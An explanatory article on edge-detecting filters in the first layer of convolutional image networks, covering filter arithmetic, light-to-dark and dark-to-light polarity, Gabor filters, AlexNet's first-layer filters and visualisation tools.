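# Edge-detecting filters in the first layer of convolutional image networks: light-to-dark and dark-to-light detectors and their responses

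## How a filter detects an edge and its direction

A convolutional image network is a program that processes a picture in layers to produce an output, such as the name of the object in the picture. It has many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure changes in small steps until the outputs fit a collection of example images. Only the first layer, conv1, works directly on the pixels. Its weights form small grids called filters, and when researchers display these filters from a trained network as images, many show a light band next to a dark one. Such a filter is an edge detector. It gives a large positive response where brightness changes in one particular direction, and the same layer often contains another filter with nearly opposite weights, which responds where brightness changes the other way.

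An edge is a place where brightness changes a lot over a short distance, such as the outline of a table against a wall or the rim of a shadow. It has a position, an orientation and a polarity, meaning which side is lighter. First-layer filters tend to come in opposite pairs because of polarity and the way a network handles negative numbers.

### Pixels, weights and a sliding sum

A computer stores a grayscale image as a grid of numbers, one per pixel. On the common 8-bit scale, 0 is black and 255 is white (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). A colour image has three such grids, for red, green and blue. A filter is a much smaller grid of numbers, called weights, which can be positive, negative or zero.

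The computation is short. Following the textbook account in Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutions for Images*, one lays the filter over the top-left corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. The filter then moves one pixel to the right for the next sum, and so on to the end of the row and down through the rest of the image. In symbols, the response at row r and column c is

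z(r, c) = b + Σᵢ Σⱼ w(i, j) · x(r + i, c + j)

Here x is the image and w(i, j) is the weight in row i and column j of the filter, counting from zero. The bias b is a single number that the network learns along with the weights and adds at every position. Many networks then apply a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces each response z with max(0, z), so positive responses stay the same and negative ones become zero. The grid of one filter's responses at every position is its activation map, called a feature map in some textbooks.

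A filter uses the same weights at every position because, as Ng explains in the lecture slides *Convolutional Neural Networks*, a vertical edge detector that is useful in one part of an image is probably useful in another. Sharing weights also keeps their number small. On a colour image, a 3×3 filter has a 3×3 grid of weights for each of the three colours, or 27 weights. The filter adds all 27 products together, so it still outputs one number per position. Ten such filters, each with its own bias, have 280 adjustable numbers in total, regardless of the image's size.

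An activation map is usually smaller than the image, because the filter has to fit inside the image. An image of n×n pixels and a filter of f×f weights give a map with n − f + 1 entries per side. Padding adds a border p pixels wide, usually of zeros, around the image, and the stride s is the number of pixels the filter moves at each step. With padding and stride, the map has (n + 2p − f)/s + 1 entries per side, rounded down. A 3×3 filter on an unpadded 7×7 image produces a 5×5 map at stride 1 and a 3×3 map at stride 2, so a longer stride reduces computation but records the position of an edge less precisely.

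### One edge, worked through

Ng's slides give a small example of an edge detector. The image is 6×6, with three columns of 10s followed by three columns of 0s, so a vertical edge runs down the middle with the light side on the left. The filter has positive weights on its left and negative weights on its right. The bias is zero and the stride is 1.

```
       image               filter          response

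10 10 10  0  0  0
10 10 10  0  0  0                        0  30  30   0
10 10 10  0  0  0         1  0 -1        0  30  30   0
10 10 10  0  0  0         1  0 -1        0  30  30   0
10 10 10  0  0  0         1  0 -1        0  30  30   0
10 10 10  0  0  0
```

At the far left the filter covers only 10s, so each row contributes 10·1 + 10·0 + 10·(−1) = 0 and the total is 0. One step to the right it covers two columns of 10 and one of 0, so each row contributes 10·1 + 10·0 + 0·(−1) = 10, and the three rows total 30. After another step it covers one column of 10 and two of 0, which again gives 30. At the far right it covers only 0s, and the response is 0. Moving the filter down changes nothing, since the rows of the image are all alike. The response is therefore zero on both flat halves and large at the boundary. The band of large responses is two columns wide because a filter three pixels across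 straddles the boundary at two positions, but that width would be negligible in a photograph a thousand pixels wide.

If the image is mirrored, the 0s are on the left and the 10s on the right. The boundary is in the same place and the step in brightness is just as large, but the 10s now lie under the negative weights, so each row of the map reads 0, −30, −30, 0. The size of the response still indicates the edge, and the minus sign shows that the right side is now the lighter one. A ReLU then sets all of these numbers to zero. This gives the mirrored image the same map as a blank one, so this filter's output alone no longer contains the information later layers would need to distinguish them.

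A filter with the signs reversed, (−1, 0, 1) in each row, detects the lost edge. It turns the mirrored image into 0, 30, 30, 0 and the original image into negative numbers, which the ReLU sets to zero.

| One row of the image | Filter (1, 0, −1) | Same, after ReLU | Negated filter (−1, 0, 1), after ReLU | Absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 10 10 0 0 0 | 0, 30, 30, 0 | 0, 30, 30, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 30, 30, 0 |
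| 0 0 0 10 10 10 | 0, −30, −30, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 30, 30, 0 | 0, 30, 30, 0 |

The last column shows the result if the network took the absolute value of the response instead of applying a ReLU. One filter could then detect both edges, but it would respond identically to each, so the polarity would be lost. A pair of opposite filters, each followed by a ReLU, preserves both the strength and the polarity. Subtracting the second rectified response from the first recovers the original signed response, and adding them gives its absolute value. This requires a second filter, even though its response before the ReLU is just the first filter's with the sign changed.

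Real images contain both light-to-dark and dark-to-light edges, because a dark object on a light background has one on each side. *Dive into Deep Learning* applies a filter with two weights, (1, −1), to an image of a vertical black band four pixels wide on a white background. The response is 1 at the left border of the band, where white changes to black, −1 at the right border, and 0 everywhere else. After a ReLU, only the response at the left border would remain. When the textbook turns the image so that the band is horizontal, the response is 0 everywhere, because neighbouring pixels within each row are equal.

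The same chapter shows that an edge filter can be learned. A program starts with two random weights, compares the filter's output on the banded image with the correct output, and adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error. After ten rounds, one run produced weights of about 1.04 and −0.93, close to the 1 and −1 of the hand-made filter. A real network that learns to name objects has a much harder problem, because it isn't given a map of edges. Here the correct output already marked every edge with its sign, so training only had to recover the rule that produced those marks.

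### Direction, and what to call it

Whether an edge is light-to-dark or dark-to-light depends on the direction in which one reads the image. The edge in Ng's original image, for example, goes from light to dark only if one reads from left to right. By convention, one reads from left to right, or from top to bottom if the edge is horizontal. A light-to-dark detector has a positive response where brightness falls in that direction, and a dark-to-light detector has a positive response where it rises. The filter with rows (1, 0, −1) is therefore a light-to-dark detector, and its negative is a dark-to-light detector.

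For horizontal edges, Ng uses the same weights rotated 90 degrees, with a top row of 1s, a middle row of 0s and a bottom row of −1s. This is also a light-to-dark filter, reading downwards. In the slides, Ng applies it to an image of four blocks in a checkerboard pattern, with 10s at top left and bottom right and 0s in the other two corners. The two middle rows of the resulting map are both 30, 10, −10, −30. The response is 30 on the left, where brightness falls from top to bottom, and −30 on the right, where it rises. The 10 and −10 occur where the filter covers part of each edge and their contributions partly cancel. Because the filter produces only one number for its whole window, a small response can come from a faint edge or from two strong edges of opposite polarity.

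The names "light-to-dark" and "dark-to-light" can get swapped by accident because sources use filters with opposite signs and because "convolution" has two meanings. Birchfield's standard filter for horizontal changes in brightness, the Prewitt kernel, has rows of (−1, 0, 1), so a positive result means brightness increases to the right. This is the negative of Ng's filter, and under the convention above it is a dark-to-light detector. In mathematics, convolving an image with a filter means rotating the filter by 180 degrees before sliding it over the image. The operation described above omits the rotation and is called cross-correlation, but neural network libraries call it convolution. The rotation makes no difference to a blurring filter that looks the same either way up, but Birchfield points out that it changes the sign of an edge filter's result. A network that learns its weights is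 unaffected, as *Dive into Deep Learning* explains, because under strict convolution it would learn the rotated filters. However, copying a filter from one program into another may reverse all the polarities.

The gradient is a pair of numbers that describes how fast brightness changes as one moves right (Iₓ) and down (I_y). Birchfield gives its length as √(Iₓ² + I_y²), which measures how sharp the change is, and its angle as atan2(I_y, Iₓ), which gives the direction of the steepest increase in brightness, at right angles to the edge. This angle covers a full 360 degrees, while the orientation of an edge covers only 180, since a vertical line turned upside down is still vertical. Each orientation therefore has two possible gradient directions, one for each polarity.

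Suppose the brightness under the dark-to-light filter (−1, 0, 1) rises steadily by g per pixel in a direction that makes an angle δ with the rightward horizontal. The nine products then add up to a response of 6g · cos δ. The response is largest at δ = 0 and falls to half that at 60 degrees. It is zero at 90 degrees, where the brightness changes only from top to bottom, and −6g at 180 degrees, where the edge is vertical again but its light side is on the left. The filter therefore responds to edges over a wide range of orientations, but its response is positive only when the brightness increases from left to right.

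### Flat areas, contrast and bias

The nine weights in Ng's filter add up to zero, so flat areas produce no response. If every pixel under the filter has the same value k, the weighted sum is k times the sum of the weights, which is zero. If each row were (1, 0, −0.9) instead, the weights would add up to 0.3, and a flat area of brightness 200 would produce a response of 60, twice the response to the edge in the worked example.

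For the same reason, adding a constant to the whole image has no effect. A step from 210 down to 200 gives the same 30 as a step from 10 down to 0. The response is proportional to the difference between the two sides. Any vertical step of size d gives 3d, so a step from 100 to 0 gives 300. Halving the contrast of a photograph halves every response in the map, apart from the bias.

A negative bias adds a threshold to this proportional response. With b = −20, the light-to-dark filter produces 3d − 20, and the ReLU sets negative values to zero, so only steps above 6⅔ produce a response. A step of 10 now gives 10 instead of 30, a step of 5 gives nothing, and a step of 100 still gives 280. Small fluctuations from camera noise or faint texture disappear from the map, while strong edges remain. With a positive bias of b = 20, every flat area produces 20, and a weak dark-to-light edge with a step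 of 5 produces −15 + 20 = 5. The reversed edge then appears in the map as a dip below its surroundings instead of vanishing.

Noise is also the reason the filter has three identical rows, when one would find the edge. Averaging along the edge cancels much of the random variation and leaves the step intact. Birchfield scaled several edge filters to respond equally to an ideal edge, then measured their responses to pure noise on a flat area. The standard deviation was 20.93 for a single row (−1, 0, 1) and 12.29 for the three-row Prewitt kernel. However, the three-row filter covers a larger area and needs an edge that stays fairly straight across it.

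### Gabor filters: edges and lines

Trained filters, those of the 2012 network AlexNet among them, are usually larger and smoother than these grids of ones and zeros, and many contain several stripes that fade towards the border. The standard description of such a shape is the Gabor function, a wave multiplied by a bell curve. Mély and Serre (2016), in *Towards a theory of computation in the visual cortex*, write the weight at position (i, j) as

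w(i, j) = exp(−(u² + γ²v²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πu/λ + φ)

with u = i cos θ + j sin θ and v = −i sin θ + j cos θ.

Here i and j are the distances to the right of and below the centre of the filter. The angle θ sets the orientation of the stripes, which are vertical when θ = 0. The distance from the centre is u across the stripes and v along them. The exponential is the bell curve, which makes the weights fade out, and σ sets its width. The aspect ratio γ sets how far the filter extends along its stripes, and when γ is below 1 the filter is longer in that direction than across. The cosine is the wave. Its wavelength λ is the distance from one light stripe to the next, and some papers use the frequency f = 1/λ instead. The phase φ sets where the light and dark stripes are relative to the centre. Filters with the same shape can have larger or smaller weights, so fitting a Gabor function to real weights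 also requires an amplitude that multiplies the whole expression.

For polarity the phase is what matters. With vertical stripes, and positive weights drawn as light, four values stand out:

| Phase φ | Weights around the centre | Largest response |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | light stripe, dark on both sides | light line |
| 90° | light on the left, dark on the right | light-to-dark edge |
| 180° | dark stripe, light on both sides | dark line |
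| 270° | dark on the left, light on the right | dark-to-light edge |

Adding 180 degrees to a Gabor filter's phase reverses the sign of the cosine, and so of every weight. This holds for any starting phase, so two Gabor filters that differ only by 180 degrees in phase are an exact opposite-polarity pair.

Filters with a phase of 90 or 270 degrees are odd, meaning the weight at any point is the negative of the weight at the opposite point across the centre. Filters with a phase of 0 or 180 degrees are even, with equal weights at opposite points. Rotating a filter by 180 degrees swaps each point with its opposite, which is equivalent to replacing φ with −φ in the formula. An odd filter therefore becomes its own negative, so a light-to-dark detector becomes a dark-to-light detector. An even filter is unchanged. No rotation turns a light-line detector into a dark-line detector, so a network that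 has both must have learned both. Phases in between give mixed shapes. For example, the same 180-degree rotation changes a phase of 45 degrees to −45 degrees, which gives neither the original filter nor its negative.

After a ReLU, an even filter responds to edges of either polarity, while an odd filter responds to only one. For example, a 3×3 even filter can have (−1, 2, −1) in each row, which again adds up to zero. On an image whose rows read 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 0, a thin light line, it gives −30, 60, −30, 0, with its peak on the line. The odd filter (1, 0, −1) gives −30, 0, 30, 0 for the same line, with zero at the centre and opposite signs on the two sides, where the brightness first rises and then falls. On Ng's image the even filter gives 0, 30, −30, 0, and on the mirrored image it gives 0, −30, 30, 0. After a ReLU, one positive response remains in both cases, always just on the lighter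 side of the boundary, so only its position differs.

The two kinds also differ slightly on flat areas. The weights of an odd filter cancel in pairs, so they add up to exactly zero. If the grid is treated as continuous, the weights of a Gabor filter add up to a value proportional to cos φ · exp(−2π²σ²/λ²). With φ = 0 this is small but not zero. The exponential factor is about 0.007 when σ is half a wavelength and 0.29 when σ is a quarter of one, so a light-line detector with few stripes responds a little to plain brightness unless something else, such as its bias, offsets this.

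More stripes and a longer shape also make a filter more selective about orientation. Birchfield applied Gabor filters tuned to four orientations to bars at the same four orientations. The filter for 0 degrees gave 2580 for the bar at 0 degrees, 612 for the bars 45 degrees away on either side and 343 for the bar at right angles. Its response at 45 degrees was therefore about 24 per cent of the maximum, compared with 71 per cent under the cosine rule for the small edge filter. The comparison is rough because the Gabor responses are to bars, while the cosine rule is for steady ramps of brightness.

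Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs*, trained a network on small grayscale photographs and found that Gabor functions approximate the 64 filters, each 7×7, of its main first layer. They had built the network to resemble the early visual system, with a single extra filter ahead of that layer, so the layer received that filter's output rather than raw pixels.

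### Simple cells

Much of this vocabulary comes from research on the brain. Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex*, recorded from 303 single cells in anaesthetised cats while projecting patterns of light onto a screen, and classed 233 of the cells as simple. A simple cell has excitatory regions, where light raises its firing rate, beside inhibitory regions, where light lowers it, with straight, parallel boundaries between them. Diffuse light over the whole field had little or no effect because the two kinds of region nearly balance, much like weights that add up to zero. In 17 of the cells, Hubel and Wiesel found only one region of each kind. The best stationary stimulus for these cells was a light area next to a dark one, with the border exactly on the boundary, and the cell fired either when the pattern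 came on or when it went off, depending on which side was bright. Hubel and Wiesel (1968), in *Receptive fields and functional architecture of monkey striate cortex*, found that this side-by-side arrangement was also among the most common simple fields in monkeys. The usual model of a simple cell, which Mély and Serre review, is a Gabor-weighted sum followed by a nonlinear function, often half-linear rectification, which is another name for the ReLU. Menke (2026), in *Curvature Blindness from Polarity Breaks and Orientation Channel Fragmentation in V1*, attributes this rectification to the fact that a cell cannot fire below its resting rate. Negative responses therefore drop to zero, and edges of opposite polarity activate separate populations of simple cells (complex cells respond to both). Menke's model also has a threshold, at about 5 per cent contrast, below which no cell responds detectably.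 Contrast here is the difference between the two brightnesses divided by their sum, so 210 beside 200 has far lower contrast than 10 beside 0, although Ng's filter gives 30 for both. The responses of real cells also level off as their input grows stronger, whereas the output of a ReLU keeps rising.

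## AlexNet: what its 96 first-layer filters respond to

AlexNet is a convolutional network that names the main object in a photograph, and the edge detectors in its first layer came from training alone. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton introduced the network in 2012 in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017 reprint). They trained it on about 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection that paid workers had labelled by hand. Each photograph had one of 1,000 labels, such as "Pomeranian" or "tennis ball", and no label gave the position or direction of an edge. A version of the network won the 2012 ImageNet contest with a top-5 error of 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Top-5 error is the share of test images whose correct label is not among the network's five most probable answers.

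### The layer and its training

The first layer has 96 filters. Each covers 11×11 pixels and has separate weights for red, green and blue, which makes 363 weights per filter and 34,848 in the layer, about 0.06 per cent of the network's 60 million. Each filter moves across the image 4 pixels at a time and produces a 55×55 map, so the layer has 290,400 outputs per image. The AlexNet paper gives an input 224 pixels wide, which would make only 54 positions per side without padding. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, used a copy of AlexNet whose input is 227 pixels wide, which gives exactly 55.

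Before training, Krizhevsky and colleagues subtracted each pixel's average over the training images from its value, so an input number is positive where the pixel is brighter than average and negative where it is darker. During training, the program compared the network's output with the correct label and traced the error back through the layers to calculate how each weight should change. The first-layer filters had no target of their own, so training adjusted them only for their effect on the probability of the correct label.

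Krizhevsky and colleagues also trained on random crops and mirror images of the photographs to add variety. Mirroring turns every vertical light-to-dark edge into a dark-to-light one, so the network receives both polarities equally often. Mirroring doesn't reverse horizontal edges, since a bright sky is still above the dark ground in the mirror image.

After the ReLU, AlexNet applies local response normalisation. This divides each response by (2 + 0.0001 · S)^0.75, where S is the sum of the squared responses of five filters at the same position, usually the filter itself and two on either side of it in the layer's numbering. A response of 100 becomes about 44 if the other four filters give zero, and about 23 if they also give 100. A filter's output for an edge therefore also depends on which other filters respond to it.

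### Why the weights make a picture

A first-layer filter has three weights at each of its 121 positions, just as a colour pixel has three numbers. A program can therefore rescale the weights to the range 0 to 255 and display the filter as a tiny colour picture.

Filters in AlexNet's later layers can't be shown as colour images in this way. A second-layer filter has 48 weights at each of its 5×5 positions, one for every activation map it receives, and no screen colour has 48 components. In his lecture slides *Deep learning 9.1. Looking at parameters*, Fleuret displays such weights as separate greyscale grids, one per map, and notes that it is difficult to work out from them what a filter does. A second-layer filter also multiplies the outputs of other filters, so a bright square in one of its grids stands for a response to some edge or colour instead of an amount of light.

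Pospisil and colleagues stretched each of the 96 filters separately to the full range of colours, which makes the patterns easier to see but hides the size of the weights. A filter with weights between −0.3 and 0.3 can look just as vivid as one with weights between −0.003 and 0.003, although it responds a hundred times more strongly to the same patch. Stretching can also move zero away from mid-grey. If the weights run from −0.1 to 0.3, a weight of zero appears at a quarter of full brightness.

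### The patch that excites a filter most

The picture of a first-layer filter also shows the image patch that excites it most, if one compares only patches of equal norm. The norm of a patch, ‖x‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, point out that this follows from the first layer being linear. If w is the list of a filter's 363 weights and x the list of the 363 numbers beneath it, the response before the ReLU is

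z = b + w · x = b + ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos α

where α is the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors. For a given filter and a fixed norm, only cos α can vary. It reaches its maximum of 1 when α = 0, which means that x is w multiplied by a positive number. The best patch is therefore proportional to the filter. The bias adds the same amount for every patch, and a ReLU never reverses the order of two responses, so neither changes the result.

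The response is lowest at α = 180 degrees, where x is proportional to −w, the filter's own pattern with light and dark exchanged. In an exact opposite-polarity pair, the best patch for one filter is therefore the worst for the other.

Ng's 3×3 light-to-dark filter has (1, 0, −1) in each row and a norm of √6. Its response is 6 to a patch with the same values as the filter, and 4.9 to a sharp step of equal norm, with about (0.82, 0.82, −0.82) in each row. At equal norm, then, the filter responds more strongly to a change that passes through grey than to an abrupt one.

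The patches must have equal norm, because otherwise raising the contrast could always produce a larger response. If each pixel can instead take any value between −1 and 1, the best patch is a hard-edged version of the filter, with 1 under every positive weight and −1 under every negative weight.

No such formula exists for later layers, because their responses depend on the nonlinear steps of the layers before them. Erhan and colleagues instead started from random pixels and changed them step by step in the direction that increased a unit's response, resetting the norm each time. They tried nine random starts per unit, and for third-layer units most starts led to roughly the same pattern. They used non-convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits and on small patches of natural images.

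Pospisil and colleagues measured how AlexNet's filters respond to strong edges. They showed the network 362 simple white shapes on black and the same number of ImageNet photographs. Shapes 32 pixels across produced a wider range of first-layer responses than the photographs did, and they attribute this to high-contrast edges that lined up with parts of the filters. Shapes 64 pixels across did not, because they often covered a filter's whole 11-pixel window.

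### Edges, gratings and blobs

Krizhevsky and colleagues found filters selective for particular orientations and frequencies, along with coloured blobs. The simplest oriented filters have one light region next to one dark region. A picture of such a filter shows its polarity, because the image patch that produces the strongest response looks like the filter. A filter that is light on the left detects light-to-dark edges, reading left to right, and one that is light at the bottom detects dark-to-light edges, reading top to bottom.

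Other oriented filters have several narrow stripes and are called gratings. They respond to repeated stripes of the right width more than to a single edge. For example, take one row of eight weights from each kind of filter:

| Input row | Edge filter (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1) | Grating (1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| One edge: 10, 10, 10, 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 40 | 0 |
| One edge, two pixels further left: 10, 10, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 20 | 20 |
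| Stripes: 10, 10, 0, 0, 10, 10, 0, 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Stripes with light and dark exchanged: 0, 0, 10, 10, 0, 0, 10, 10 | 0 | −40 |

The last row shows that a grating has a polarity too. However, sliding the stripes in the third row by two pixels, half their wavelength, also produces the fourth row. For a long grating, reversing the polarity is almost the same as shifting the pattern by half a wavelength, whereas no shift turns a single light-to-dark edge into a dark-to-light one.

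Tamura (2025), in *Acquisition of similar properties by filters in the same stream*, measured two striped filters from a network modelled on AlexNet. Both are colourless and respond most strongly to vertical stripes, with orientations of 1.24 and 1.69 degrees. The two filters are near-opposites. Their phases differ by 153.8 degrees, where 180 would be an exact reversal, and their responses to 1,000 images have a correlation of −0.62. Other researchers have measured how close AlexNet's own filters come to exact reversal.

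Blobs have no preferred orientation. Fleuret describes one AlexNet filter as responding to a round green spot on red and another as detecting a dark spot in the top right corner. *Visualizing and Understanding*, a set of course notes, describes what appears to be the first filter as a green blob surrounded by purple, so colours judged by eye are only approximate. A blob with a surround also has an opposite, with the colours of the centre and surround exchanged. Some blobs have no surround and respond to large areas of one colour, which makes them poor at locating edges.

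### Colour edges and their polarity

If a filter's red, green and blue weights are all the same, its picture is grey and it responds to brightness. If they differ, it can respond to a boundary between two colours that are equally bright. For example, a 3×3 filter can have Ng's weights (1, 0, −1) in each row for red, the negative of these for blue, and zeros for green. Three edges with a step of 10 then give the following responses:

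| Edge, from left to right | Red part | Blue part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red to blue | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Blue to red | −30 | −30 | −60 |
| Light grey to dark grey | 30 | −30 | 0 |

This filter detects red-to-blue edges and does not respond to the grey one. The polarity of a colour edge is the order of its two colours. After a ReLU, a network needs two opposite filters to detect both orders, as it does for brightness. In a picture of the weights, the left column would be orange and the right column sky blue, because a green weight of zero appears at half brightness.

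In *An analysis of information segregation in parallel streams*, Tamura (2024) found a real filter of this type, with horizontal yellow and blue regions, in a variant of AlexNet, though such filters were a small minority. Tamura gave each filter a colour index, which is 0 when the three colour grids have the same pattern and 1 when two of them are opposites. An orientation index, also from 0 to 1, measured how much stronger the pattern was at the preferred orientation than at right angles to it. One red filter scored 0.994 for colour and 0.027 for orientation, while a filter with slanted stripes scored 0.001 and 0.770. In all 16 networks Tamura trained, the more colour-selective filters tended to be less selective for orientation and to have coarser patterns.

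### One graphics card for edges, another for colour

Krizhevsky and colleagues split AlexNet across two graphics cards, with 48 first-layer filters on each, because a single card had only 3 gigabytes of memory. The second-layer filters on each card received maps only from that card, and the third layer was the first to combine maps from both. After training, one card had mostly colourless first-layer filters and the other had mostly coloured ones. Krizhevsky and colleagues reported that this split appeared in every run, whatever the random starting weights, although the cards could swap roles.

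*Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) suggests that a feedback loop concentrated the colour filters in one half of AlexNet, since nothing in the design assigned them there. If one half happens to begin with slightly more colour filters, its second layer benefits more from using colour, which makes further colour filters in that half more useful. Voss and colleagues saw the same division when they retrained AlexNet, when they split the first layers of other architectures in two, and when they trained on Places, a dataset of scenes, instead of ImageNet. In a small network with four branches, the filters also separated by frequency, with fine black-and-white patterns in one branch and coarse colour patterns in another.

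There is evidence that the connections favour this division even without separate cards. Voss and colleagues analysed the weights between the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, which does not divide those layers, and found that the largest source of variation in which filters connected to which was whether they were coloured or black and white.

Tamura's 2024 results are less uniform. Tamura kept the two halves apart through all five convolutional layers and tested whether their filters differed by more than chance would explain. They differed in colour selectivity in 12 of the 16 networks and in orientation selectivity in 10. The degree of separation had almost no correlation with classification accuracy (0.026), so networks that mixed the two kinds of filter tended to be about as accurate as those that separated them. Tamura's networks kept the halves apart through more layers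 than AlexNet does, so the results don't directly contradict the original report, but they show that a split architecture doesn't always produce a clear division.

### What Zeiler and Fergus changed

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) ran ImageNet's 50,000 validation images through their own version of AlexNet and kept the nine image patches that excited each displayed filter most. For a first-layer edge filter, these patches may come from unrelated objects, but they have to match the filter's orientation and polarity to give a strong response. The patches don't have equal norms, so high contrast also helps a patch into the top nine. The method shows what a filter responds to most strongly, but not the many weaker edges it also detects.

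Zeiler and Fergus displayed AlexNet's first layer and found very fine and very coarse patterns, with little in between. Some filters were "dead", meaning that they had no useful pattern. The second layer contained aliasing artefacts, which Zeiler and Fergus attributed to the first layer's stride of 4. Tamura similarly excluded 11 of the 128 filters in one network because they were flat.

Aliasing occurs when measurements are too far apart to follow a pattern. Suppose a grating filter passes over stripes that repeat every 5 pixels. At a stride of 4, each step covers four fifths of a wavelength, which changes the response just as moving the filter back one fifth would. The activation map therefore repeats every five steps, or 20 pixels, so later layers receive the fine stripes as broad ones. Stripes avoid aliasing if they repeat at intervals of more than twice the stride, which means more than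 8 pixels for a stride of 4. At a stride of 2 the limit is 4 pixels, so the map can represent the 5-pixel stripes correctly.

Zeiler and Fergus reduced the filters to 7×7 and the stride to 2. The table compares their copy of AlexNet with the revised network.

| | Copy of AlexNet | Revised network |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer filter size | 11×11 | 7×7 |
| Weights per filter | 363 | 147 |
| Stride | 4 | 2 |
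| Shortest wavelength before aliasing | 8 pixels | 4 pixels |
| Top-1 error, validation images | 40.5% | 38.4% |
| Top-5 error, validation images | 18.1% | 16.5% |

The new filters were more distinctive, fewer of them were dead, and the artefacts disappeared from the second layer. A few filters grew much larger than the rest during training, so Zeiler and Fergus scaled down any filter whose root-mean-square weight exceeded 0.1.

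It's not clear how much of the lower error came from the first layer, because the revised network also had a stride of 2 in its second layer and full connections in layers four and five, which AlexNet had split between the cards. Edge and colour responses are also of limited use for identifying objects. When Zeiler and Fergus trained a simple classifier on the first layer's output alone, it reached 44.8 per cent accuracy on Caltech-101, a smaller collection of object photographs, compared with 86.2 per cent using the fifth layer's output.

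### First layers since AlexNet

AlexNet's 11×11 filters are now a historical design. *Repeating versus Nonrepeating Fast Radio Bursts* (2025), an astronomy paper, describes the first layer of ResNet, a later family of networks, as having 7×7 filters with a stride of 2. Zeiler and Fergus chose the same size and stride. Birchfield's 2026 textbook still describes oriented edge and blob detectors as a common result of training, whatever the task.

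However, first-layer filters are not always smooth. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, trained a ResNet-34 on ImageNet and found noisy, fine-grained patterns in its first layer. They then trained another ResNet-34 to imitate a network trained on data from an event camera, a sensor that records only changes in brightness. When this second ResNet-34 learned from that network's outputs alone, it developed smooth filters, including Gabor-like edge detectors and filters that contrast two colours. It reached 53.5 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 73.9 per cent for the ordinary ResNet-34. The gap is probably because the network it imitated was a weak classifier, but smooth filters evidently do not guarantee accuracy. The course notes show clear edges and opposing colours in the first layers of ResNet-18 and ResNet-101, so how a network is trained may matter as much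 as its architecture.

In some networks, edge detection starts later. ConvNeXt divides the image into separate 4×4 blocks in its first layer, which leaves little room for a filter with several stripes. According to *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025), ConvNeXt learns its spatial patterns in later layers, through 7×7 filters that each work on a single feature map. In AlexNet's time, the all-convolutional network in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) was already an exception, with Gabor filters appearing only in the third layer.

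## The Deep Visualization Toolbox: where the detectors fire on real images

A picture of a filter's weights shows which patch would activate it most, but not where it responds in an ordinary scene. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Deep Visualization Toolbox, a free program that feeds webcam images to a trained network and shows every filter's activation map as the scene changes. The program grew out of *Playing with Convnets*, a 2014 conference demonstration by Yosinski and Lipson in which visitors stood in front of a camera and watched the activations they caused.

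### The tool and its maps

The Toolbox's network is nearly identical to AlexNet, and Yosinski and colleagues trained it on the same ImageNet photographs. The only difference they mention is that their network normalises responses after pooling, a step that shrinks each map by keeping only the largest response in each small neighbourhood.

The first layer produces 96 maps of 55×55 responses. The Toolbox draws each map as a small greyscale image and arranges them in a ten-by-ten grid, 550 pixels on each side, with four places left empty. Even this layer, the largest in the network, fits on a computer screen. Yosinski and colleagues point out that the network has a single path from input to output, so everything it uses to classify an image has to pass through each layer. Later layers therefore can't recover an edge that leaves no trace in any of the 96 maps.

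A four-minute video introduces the program, according to the instructions reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *Deep Visualization Toolbox* page. CS231n's *Understanding and visualizing ConvNets*, notes on a 2016 lecture that included the video, describes the video's first-layer units as "light to dark or dark to light". For later layers, the notes list units that respond to heads and shoulders, cats, wrinkled clothes and text.

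The paper's main example comes from the fifth convolutional layer, conv5, which has 256 maps of 13×13 responses each. Map 151 responds to faces. ImageNet has no face category, but many of its photographs contain faces, and Yosinski and colleagues suggest that the network learned to detect them because they help to identify other things. The map responded to human faces, a cat and lions, and it kept responding when a person in front of the webcam changed position or lighting. A first-layer edge detector, by contrast, responds to the outline of a face, a book or a door frame alike, and its map changes when the outline moves, turns or swaps its light and dark sides.

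Live images also reveal responses that a short list of top-activating images leaves out. The nine training images that most strongly activated unit 2 in conv5 were dog faces, but in one scene the unit responded to flowers on a blanket.

### A dark mug in front of a bright wall

Suppose a dark mug sits on a white shelf in front of a white wall. The wall and shelf have a brightness of 200, and the mug has a brightness of 50. Ng's 3×3 filter has a response of 3d to a vertical step of size d. Across the middle of the image, it gives the following responses.

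At the mug's left edge, brightness falls from 200 to 50, so only the light-to-dark detector responds, with 3 × 150 = 450. At the right edge, brightness rises from 50 to 200, so only the dark-to-light detector responds, also with 450. Both detectors give 0 inside the mug and on the wall. The light-to-dark map therefore shows the mug's left edge, and the dark-to-light map shows its right edge.

The same filters turned by 90 degrees divide the top from the bottom:

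| Contour of the mug | Brightness in reading direction | Detector that responds |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 200 to 50 | light-to-dark, vertical edges |
| Right | 50 to 200 | dark-to-light, vertical edges |
| Top | 200 to 50 | light-to-dark, horizontal edges |
| Bottom | 50 to 200 | dark-to-light, horizontal edges |

No single map contains the whole outline. At a rounded corner, where the contour runs diagonally, a vertical and a horizontal detector both respond, each more weakly than to a contour in its own orientation. The handle adds more contours because the wall is visible through it. Brightness falls at the left side of the mug's body, rises at the gap, falls at the handle and rises again at the wall, so the two vertical detectors respond alternately from left to right. If the mug were white and the wall dark, every contour would appear in the opposite detector's map.

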